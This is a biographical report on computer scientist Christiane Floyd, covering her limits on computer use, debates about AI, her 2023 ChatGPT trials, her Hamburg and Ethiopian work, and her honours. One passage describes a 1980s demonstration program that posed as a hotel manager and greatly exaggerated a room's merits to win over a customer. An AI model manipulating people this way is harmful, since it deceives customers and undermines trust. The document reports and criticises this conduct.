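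His argument influenced people who did not share FIfF's politics. But an objection based on what programs can't do weakens as programs improve, and a supporter of SDI could reply that even an imperfect defense might deter an attack. Floyd's other two limits apply even when programs work.

The second limit concerns relations between people. It rules out uses of computers that rest on wrongly equating people with machines. DOCTOR would cross this limit if a clinic used it in place of a therapist. A patient might well feel better afterwards, but the clinic would be equating someone who can understand and care with a set of rules for rearranging sentences.

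The third limit is moral and political. Floyd took from Weizenbaum the principle that nobody may do with a computer what they may not do without one. A later scandal in the Netherlands, which *FIfF-Kommunikation* describes in the same issue as her speech, is a clear example. Tax authorities checked child benefit claims for fraud with software that counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded money back on mere suspicion, in some cases six-figure sums, and tens of thousands of families fell into poverty. Picking out those families by hand because of their second passport would plainly have been discrimination, and using a program did not make it acceptable.

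The third limit depends on an existing rule. There was little need to forbid comparing millions of personal records when clerks had to do it on paper, so a state that does it by computer may not be breaking any older rule. This was part of what worried opponents of the census. The limit also differs from Weizenbaum's demand, which covered tasks that people are allowed to do themselves. Psychotherapy is allowed without a computer, so only Floyd's second limit could rule out DOCTOR.

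### Are people machines?

The researchers Floyd disagreed with had a serious research programme. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". A reader's letter published by AAAI, the American AI association, quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson as writing that many AI scientists expected machines to equal and surpass human mental abilities within fifty years at most.

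Bernd Neumann, who came to Hamburg from MIT in 1971 and worked on AI there, explained the attraction of AI at the ceremony for Weizenbaum. In Oberquelle's collection he recalls that young researchers saw AI as the task of a century. They wanted to clear away old prejudices about human thinking and push humanity off a throne it had built for itself. He also cited Alan Turing's reply to people who reject thinking machines because they find the idea dreadful, which was that disliking a conclusion is no evidence against it.

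In *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, Floyd (2023) remembers a lecturer at Stanford who provoked his audience. "Of course, people are like machines," he said. "Anyone feel threatened here?" He implied that people reject the comparison out of fear, and his question is a strong reply to anyone whose objection is mainly that.

Floyd has called the claim that humans are machines a category error. But hardly anyone who makes the claim means that people are manufactured. They mean that whatever goes on in a brain could also go on in a computer, and the difference between organisms and artefacts does not refute this. The Dartmouth conjecture is narrower still, since it concerns whether intelligence can be simulated, not what people are.

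Floyd's better argument is that people have to remain responsible for what computers do. In the 1980s, Hamburg researchers built a program that played a hotel manager, to demonstrate how a computer can pursue a goal in conversation. In one sample dialogue, it greatly exaggerated a room's merits to win over a customer. Klaus Brunnstein, a colleague in the department, attacked this as irresponsible. The AI researchers answered that they were only studying methods of dialogue, and Neumann later agreed that nobody should put such a system to use. If a hotel did use it and a guest felt cheated, the guest could complain to the hotel or the programmers, but it would make no sense to hold the program to account, however fluently it talked.

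Some of Floyd's allies went further. Schinzel and Kreowski recall in FIfF's laudatio that they and Reisin demanded that computers never make decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out anti-lock brakes, which act faster than any driver. Floyd's requirement is easier to defend, since a manufacturer can answer for such brakes.

But the argument from responsibility does not show whether people are machines. If they are, some machines already bear responsibility, and a computer with all the same abilities might too. The argument works as a rule for using the computers that exist, whether or not people are machines.

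### The ChatGPT trials of 2023

In January 2023, Floyd gave the opening talk at the Weizenbaum Institute's celebration of Joseph Weizenbaum's hundredth birthday. Between April and August, she tried out ChatGPT as a source of knowledge and wrote a paper about it for the institute's journal. She was 80 by then, and she acknowledged that she was not an AI specialist and was not qualified to write the section on how ChatGPT works.

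Her grandson helped her start using ChatGPT. She asked in German about the July climate in "Nordpolen", meaning northern Poland, and it answered with four paragraphs about the North Pole. He added a hyphen, "Nord-Polen", and got a useful reply. An ordinary web search worked with the unhyphenated word.

Then she asked ChatGPT about herself. In different chats it gave her birthplace as Ludwigshafen, Leipzig and Traunstein, and it wrongly described her as an expert in formal methods. On 7 May it stated that she had died in 2021. When she objected, it apologised and correctly stated that she was born in Vienna in 1943. The next day it gave the date of her death as 14 June 2021 and her age as 77, although she would have been 78, and it stated that reputable news outlets and TU Berlin had reported her death. She replied that she was Christiane Floyd and was alive, and it responded that it was glad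 to hear so. On 9 May it again stated that she was dead.

Floyd explains the birthplaces by the way the system produces text. It builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given the preceding words, and it derives those probabilities from its training texts. In an invented example, the system gives Leipzig a probability of 4 per cent after "Christiane Floyd was born in", Ludwigshafen 3 and Vienna 2, and spreads the rest over other places. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, it will name a different town in almost every chat, and each answer will sound equally confident. For a fact that thousands of texts repeat, such as the year the First World War began, the right answer gets nearly all the probability.

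Her corrections did not retrain ChatGPT, so each new chat began without them. Within a chat, its input included everything typed so far, so it could repeat "Vienna" back to her.

Floyd insists that human errors are different. Someone who knew that she had worked in Berlin might reasonably assume she was born there, whereas ChatGPT's answer, Traunstein, makes no sense to her. But by her own explanation, the system classed her as German and supplied a German town, which is much the same kind of guess. The more important difference is that a person can say "I'm not sure" and remember being corrected. She wanted developers to give AI systems both abilities. In all her trials, ChatGPT stated only once without prompting that it lacked information, in reply to a question about Ethiopia.

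Her most interesting test concerned the First World War. She asked for an overall description and got a neat list of nine aspects with an introduction and a summary. She admitted she could not have written it nearly as fast. But the introduction left out Italy, and the item on trench warfare covered only the Western Front, leaving out the Isonzo, where Austria-Hungary fought Italy. The Eastern and Italian fronts came under "global conflict", although both were in Europe. The list included the Treaty of Versailles but not the separate peace treaties for Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. When she asked for the war from the Habsburg point of view, the answer did not mention the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, although the general description had.

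She attributed this to training texts centred on the United States. That is plausible, but she had not seen those texts, and a short American schoolbook might well make the same choices. She accepted that every text is biased, but objected that ChatGPT's answer seemed to come from nowhere in particular, whereas a reader can look up the background of a schoolbook's author.

This led her to the term "ground knowledge". Like ground meat, it no longer shows where it came from. Nobody can argue from it, because it has no source and may be different the next day. She contrasted it with Wikipedia, whose articles link to their sources and to one another. ChatGPT's answers, she said, remain "dead texts" until people discuss, check and revise them.

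### Truth by correlation

Floyd's deeper objection is that ChatGPT replaces truth with "truth by correlation". For her, looking for truth means giving reasons, citing experience and answering for what one says. ChatGPT matches patterns in a question to patterns in its training texts. She also says it works with the probability that a statement is accurate, but the system she tested chose words by how likely they were to come next, and a false sentence can be made of very likely words. If it had reliably estimated whether its statements were accurate, it could have warned her that it was guessing about Traunstein.

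She then gives a counter-argument she found while reading the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. ChatGPT learns how words relate to one another but has no experience of what they refer to, so one school of thought concludes that it cannot truly understand. But neuroscientists assume that people form a map of the world in the connections of their brains. If frequent experience shapes that map, and frequent use of words shapes the patterns in a language model, the map and the patterns might have the same structure.

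Someone who had never seen Austria could read thousands of travel reports, note which towns travellers pass through one after another, and work out that Linz lies between Vienna and Salzburg. Their map would correctly show where the towns are in relation to one another, but it would be poor for villages that few travellers mention, much as ChatGPT was poor on Floyd.

Floyd left this question to philosophers. For users, she wrote, the question is how close such understanding comes to human understanding and when it can replace human knowledge, which only experience with the systems can show. Her answer is sensible but also a large concession, because experience might show that such understanding can replace a great deal of human knowledge.

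She was less careful with ChatGPT's statements about itself. She was impressed by its clear explanation that it lacked "true understanding" and called this a revealing self-assessment. But the explanation came from the same process that had produced the false report of her death. Her own rule was that quotations from ChatGPT could illustrate her points but never confirm them, so this one could not confirm that ChatGPT lacked understanding.

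### What she asked of designers

Floyd wanted designers of AI to start from human purposes and values; she did not want people to stop using it. In this she drew on Digital Humanism, a movement based in Vienna whose manifesto appeared in 2019, and she attended its events at the city's Technical University in May 2023. She criticised Stanford's institute for human-centred AI because, in her view, it was researching a symbiosis of people and AI instead of asking what people need the systems for.

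Floyd asked for small systems that have a clear purpose and use few resources. She proposed chatbots for single subjects instead of one program for translation, research questions, images and poems. The makers of each chatbot would train it on texts about its subject, name the authors, and have it refuse questions about anything else. She also wanted users to be able to see how a system reached its answer and to correct its errors. She admitted that correction did not fit the way these systems learn, but wrote that "a solution must be found".

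Part of this aim conflicts with what she admired in ChatGPT, its command of language, which came from an enormous and varied collection of texts. A chatbot trained only on books about bark beetles, one of her test subjects, would probably write badly. Designers can get closer to her aim by restricting a large model to a chosen set of documents, but then the system is no longer small.

Floyd tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later chatbots can search the web, link to the pages they use and remember corrections between chats. A link to one of the published accounts of her life would have settled the question of her birthplace. These changes address much of her complaint about missing sources and lost corrections, although a link only helps if somebody checks that the page supports the answer.

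Other objections would remain even if every answer were correct. An account of the First World War can be accurate in every sentence and still treat the Isonzo front as minor. A pupil who hands in a flawless essay by a chatbot has not learned to write one. Floyd also asked how a doctor can take responsibility for diagnosis and treatment if the patient has talked to a chatbot first. Greater accuracy makes that question harder, because a doctor who has seen the chatbot be right a hundred times will be less inclined to check it.

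## The Hamburg chair, retirement and honours, from 1991

At the University of Hamburg, Floyd led the software engineering group together with Heinz Züllighoven, with whom she had passed notes in the Berlin seminar of 1987. Both wanted users to take part in software development, so their group could turn to a practical problem that STEPS had left open, which was how to write code that developers can easily change from one version to the next.

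### What the Hamburg group added

STEPS describes how to run a project but doesn't cover how to structure a program. According to Universität Hamburg's *Jahresbericht 2003*, the group filled this gap with the Tools and Materials approach, in which developers model the parts of a program on things people handle at work. Materials are what people work on, and tools are what they work with. In a library, a loan card would be a material, and the list in which a librarian looks up cards would be a tool. Each becomes an object, a part of the program that combines data with the operations on them. If the library extends lecturers' loans from 28 days to a whole term, the developers mostly have to change the loan card. If the 28-day rule were scattered through the code for searches, reminders and returns, they would have to find every copy.

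Staff and students built the approach into JWAM, a body of ready-made Java code for writing such programs, and a company, it-wps, grew out of that work. The department lists Floyd under evolutionary development and software in organisations, which continued her Berlin work more directly, but not under this project.

STEPS depends on developers sitting down with a system's future users, but nobody knows in advance who will use a public website. Members of the group therefore developed e-prototyping, which involves editors and designers and draws requirements from web users' feedback. This is a sensible adaptation, but it gives up a good deal, because people who comment on a website are only reacting to someone else's design.

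The Hamburg group also learned from agile methods, whatever those methods may owe to STEPS. It worked with it-wps to try out Extreme Programming, an agile method with very short cycles, and published the results. First-year students learned teamwork in an "extreme week".

Floyd kept formal methods in her teaching. *Softwaretechnik*, the chapter she and Züllighoven wrote for a German handbook of computer science (Floyd and Züllighoven, 1997), covers formal specification and program proofs in their own section, alongside structured programming and data abstraction.

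### "Social Thinking – Software Practice"

In 1999 Floyd took part in a meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl on what social science can contribute to software development. The meeting led to a 21-chapter book, *Social Thinking – Software Practice* (2002), which she edited with Yvonne Dittrich and Ralf Klischewski.

Floyd's opening chapter is called "Developing and Embedding Autooperational Form". An autooperational form is, roughly, an action described so exactly that a computer can carry it out without people. For example, a librarian who writes reminders considers the date, the reader and perhaps the reader's excuse. Developers turn part of this work into a program that sends reminders automatically, and the library then has to fit the program into its work, for instance by deciding who listens to the excuses. Clark reports in *A Review of Social Thinking–Software Practice* that Floyd called the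 people who develop and use software "actors" and the computing artefacts "agents", which distinguished people from machines as she had wanted to do since Stanford.

Clark, who taught writing, found the book clear but circular, with too many case studies. Dourish (2005), in *Review of "Social Thinking – Software Practice"*, admired how much of the book came from real projects but raised two more serious objections. The first was that software itself is missing from most of the chapters, which could just as well be about designing car parts or oven mitts. Dourish exempted Floyd's chapter from this criticism.

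The other objection does apply to Floyd. The book attributes many failures to a lack of contact with users, but Dourish was writing on a successful word processor and operating system whose designers had had very little contact with theirs. These products may have succeeded partly because customers can reject a word processor, while a clerk has to use whatever the employer buys. The makers of word processors also release many versions and hear complaints about each. This explanation supports Floyd's case for building systems in versions, but not her case for user participation, since it suggests that people who can choose among products have less need to take part in designing them.

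### The women's university and the industrial country

In 2000 Floyd helped run the International Women's University "Technology and Culture" (ifu), which FIfF describes as an experiment in university reform held on the occasion of the world exhibition in Hanover. She and Silvie Klein-Franke built up its project area on information. Floyd told TU Wien Informatics that the university showed her how deeply the United States shapes technology. She said people all over the world have to learn American terms and structures to develop software, although even a word like "knowledge" means very different things in different cultures.

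This sharpened an argument that dated from her time in Berlin, where she had advised foreign students. She came to think that Informatik, as German universities taught it, takes for granted not only the technology of an industrial country but also its kind of schooling, organisation and division of labour. In the 1980s and 1990s she had looked for ways to support computing in developing countries, but found that such aid often strengthened despotic governments. Small, cheap devices later made it possible to reach people directly.

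Her argument is much stronger for organisations than for algorithms. The syntax checker she wrote in Munich would work just as well in Addis Ababa, but STEPS might not, because it needs an employer who can spare staff for design meetings and users who feel free to contradict the developers.

### A doctoral programme in Addis Ababa

Sources disagree on when Floyd's work in Ethiopia began. TU Wien Informatics dates it from 2006, while FIfF wrote in 2021 that she had been active there for more than twenty years. Rahel Bekele of Addis Ababa University was already a guest of the Hamburg group in 2003, so the contacts began before 2006, even if the main work started that year.

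That work consisted of advising, with Tesfaye Biru, on a doctoral programme in information technology at Addis Ababa University. Biru, who adapted STEPS in his Hamburg thesis, spent the summer of 2007 with the group. By then, software engineering for developing countries was one of the group's research topics, with Ethiopia as the example, according to Universität Hamburg's *Jahresbericht 2007* (2008). Addis Ababa University's *Dejene Ejigu Dedefa* records that the programme had its own director from August 2008.

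Some of its research took up Floyd's concerns. Degif Teka, a doctoral student there, studied a software organisation in Ethiopia with Mesfin Kifle and Floyd's co-editor Dittrich. In *Usability Challenges in an Ethiopian Software Development Organization*, they observe that the distance between a system's developers and the place where others use it is larger in developing countries than in Western ones.

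### TEMACC

The largest project to come out of these contacts was TEMACC (Technology Enabled Maternal and Child Healthcare), which ran from January 2017 to March 2020 with Austrian development money. It aimed to find out whether phones and web-based systems could improve care for mothers and children in rural Ethiopia. Gustav Pomberger and Johannes Sametinger coordinated it from Linz, and Rahel Bekele coordinated it in Addis Ababa. Floyd helped build up the project and co-wrote its papers, but it was not hers alone, although the phrase "her Ethiopian team" in the speeches for one of her awards might suggest that it was.

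The lowest level of the Ethiopian health system is the health post, where two women, called health extension workers, look after about 5,000 people. Bekele, Biru and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Ethnography for Design Research*, describe how the team found out what these women and the mothers needed. The team made repeated visits of three to five days instead of living in a village for months, as an anthropologist might. They went out in pairs, one person from public health and one from technology, with at least one woman on the team, and accompanied health workers from house to house. They avoided formal interviews with the mothers. Instead, they helped with the chores, played with the children or asked whether the coffee was ready, and raised pregnancy and illness only when the women seemed at ease. Fourteen health extension workers, eight health officers and twenty mothers took part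 in this first stage.

The developers then built an Android app with pictures, text and speech. It stored everything on the phone, so mothers could use it free and without a network. Ten mothers and ten health workers, none of whom had used such technology before, tried the app and paper versions of its screens.

The first version had a numbered menu, and a voice explained what each number stood for. Even women who said they were illiterate recognised the numbers from 1 to 10. But the explanation was so long that they couldn't remember which number meant what, and some tapped the numbers without listening. The developers replaced the numbers with pictures, each with text and a recording in the local language. They also learned that some of their images were culturally inappropriate. In discussions about the health workers' software, the female health extension workers spoke much less than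 the male health officers, so the team arranged separate groups for women.

This is better evidence for prototyping than Floyd's story from Softlab, because it includes the prototype, the fault and the correction. An interview could have shown that the women knew their numbers, and a designer might well have concluded from that that a numbered menu would work.

Bekele and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the app's effect on health was not yet established. *Technology Enabled Maternal and Child healthcare in Ethiopia*, the final account from OeAD, Austria's agency for education and internationalisation, reports that the team collected data on 250 mothers at the start and 249 at the end, after nine months of use. OeAD calls the study too small to be conclusive.

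The study was certainly too small to measure an effect on deaths. Bekele and colleagues put Ethiopia's maternal mortality at 273 to 551 per 100,000. Even if all 250 women had given birth during the study, the expected number of deaths would have been only 0.7 to 1.4, so the study could not have detected it if the app had halved the risk. It could have shown a clear change in what mothers knew, but OeAD reports no scores.

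It does report what mothers told the team at home. Before the project, some had no words for matters concerning their bodies, so they could not follow the health workers' advice and soon forgot it. They could consult the app again and again until they understood the new words. Later, neighbours, including older women, came to them with questions. This is a believable account of how such an app might help, though the women were talking to the people who had given them the app.

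OeAD also draws the lesson that, in software engineering, industrial countries concentrate on building large systems and developing countries on adapting existing ones. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the Hamburg group had already observed in 2003 that its field was moving from new products towards extending and configuring old ones.

After the project ended, health workers around the town of Butajira kept using the system. Its developers turned the platform into an app about preventing coronavirus infections.

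### Retirement

Floyd's last working day in Hamburg was in September 2008. On 1 December she gave her farewell lecture, "Universität leben in der Informatik" (roughly, "Living the university in Informatik"). The University of Hamburg described its subject as her attempt to realise an inner picture of the university in its everyday life. That was probably difficult at the time, as the department had estimated in spring 2008 that its losses over ten years would soon reach a third of its professors.

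This report has already covered much of her work as emerita, a retired professor who keeps her academic standing, including TEMACC, the talk for Weizenbaum's hundredth birthday and the ChatGPT trials. According to TU Wien, she has also held several guest professorships there. The latest record of a public appearance is the Women in Tech Summit's page *Prof. Christiane Floyd*, which announces a talk in Warsaw on Wednesday 12 June. It gives no year, but the date fits 2024, when she was 81.

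### Honours

The European society EUSSET and its partner IISI gave Floyd their lifetime achievement award in 2011. They cited her for opening software engineering to social questions, bringing the theory of self-organisation into Informatik, helping to develop international courses and doctoral programmes (including the ifu and the one in Addis Ababa), and working politically for a user-friendly information society. TU Wien made her an honorary professor in 2012. TU Wien Informatics gives no formal reason for the honour. Floyd said she felt at home with the university's motto, "Technology for the people".

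On 27 October 2017 she received an honorary doctorate from Paderborn's faculty of electrical engineering, computer science and mathematics. The faculty honoured her for systematically bringing human and social aspects into software development, according to Universität Paderborn's *Erste deutsche Informatikerin Prof. Christiane Floyd erhält Ehrendoktorwürde der Uni Paderborn* (2017). The dean was Reinhard Keil, her co-worker on STEPS.

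In 2020 the German computer science society and the Klaus Tschira Foundation awarded her the Klaus Tschira Medal. Nagel quotes the society's president, who called her a "role model, pioneer, admonisher, and advocate of human-centered informatics" and praised her support for women in the field. The foundation's director praised her for using computer science to serve the common good. She received the Weizenbaum Medal on 13 November 2021 for her services to Informatik in its social context.

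Most of this praise describes a change that has already happened. At the award of the Weizenbaum Medal, Hans-Jörg Kreowski was more cautious, saying that her ideas were now widely accepted in the field but by no means always put into practice. In FIfF's view, involving users has become standard but considering ethics has not, partly because today's platforms and AI applications are too complex to understand. Kreowski also suspected that loud calls for ethics in AI served as a pretext for avoiding regulation.

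Kreowski's version is more convincing, and even "standard" may be too strong. A company that records which buttons people click can say it involves its users, even though none of them has a say in the design. The support for women shows a similar gap between approval and results. In 2007, after Floyd had taught in Hamburg for sixteen years, women made up 14 per cent of the university's Informatik students. Her being a role model was evidently not enough to change that, though no professor could have done so alone.

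### Errors in published profiles

Like ChatGPT, some published sources contain false statements about Floyd's life. EU Code Week's *Inspirational women* (2022) dates her doctorate to 1969 and her retirement to 2009, while the University of Hamburg, her employer, gives 1966 and 2008. EU Code Week and TU Wien both call her an honorary professor at Paderborn, but Paderborn's announcement mentions only an honorary doctorate.

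Women in Tech Summit gives her birthplace as Germany, but she was born in Vienna. Paderborn's headline also calls her German, and according to its text she worked for Nixdorf in Munich before her studies. The company was Siemens, and she was already a student when she first worked there. Nixdorf was a computer manufacturer based in Paderborn and later merged into a Siemens company, which may explain the error.

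Women in Tech Summit also credits her with two awards from SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the American computing society ACM. None of the institutions that honoured her mentions either award, so both are best left off the list unless ACM's own records show her as a recipient. She has no confirmed honours after the Weizenbaum Medal.
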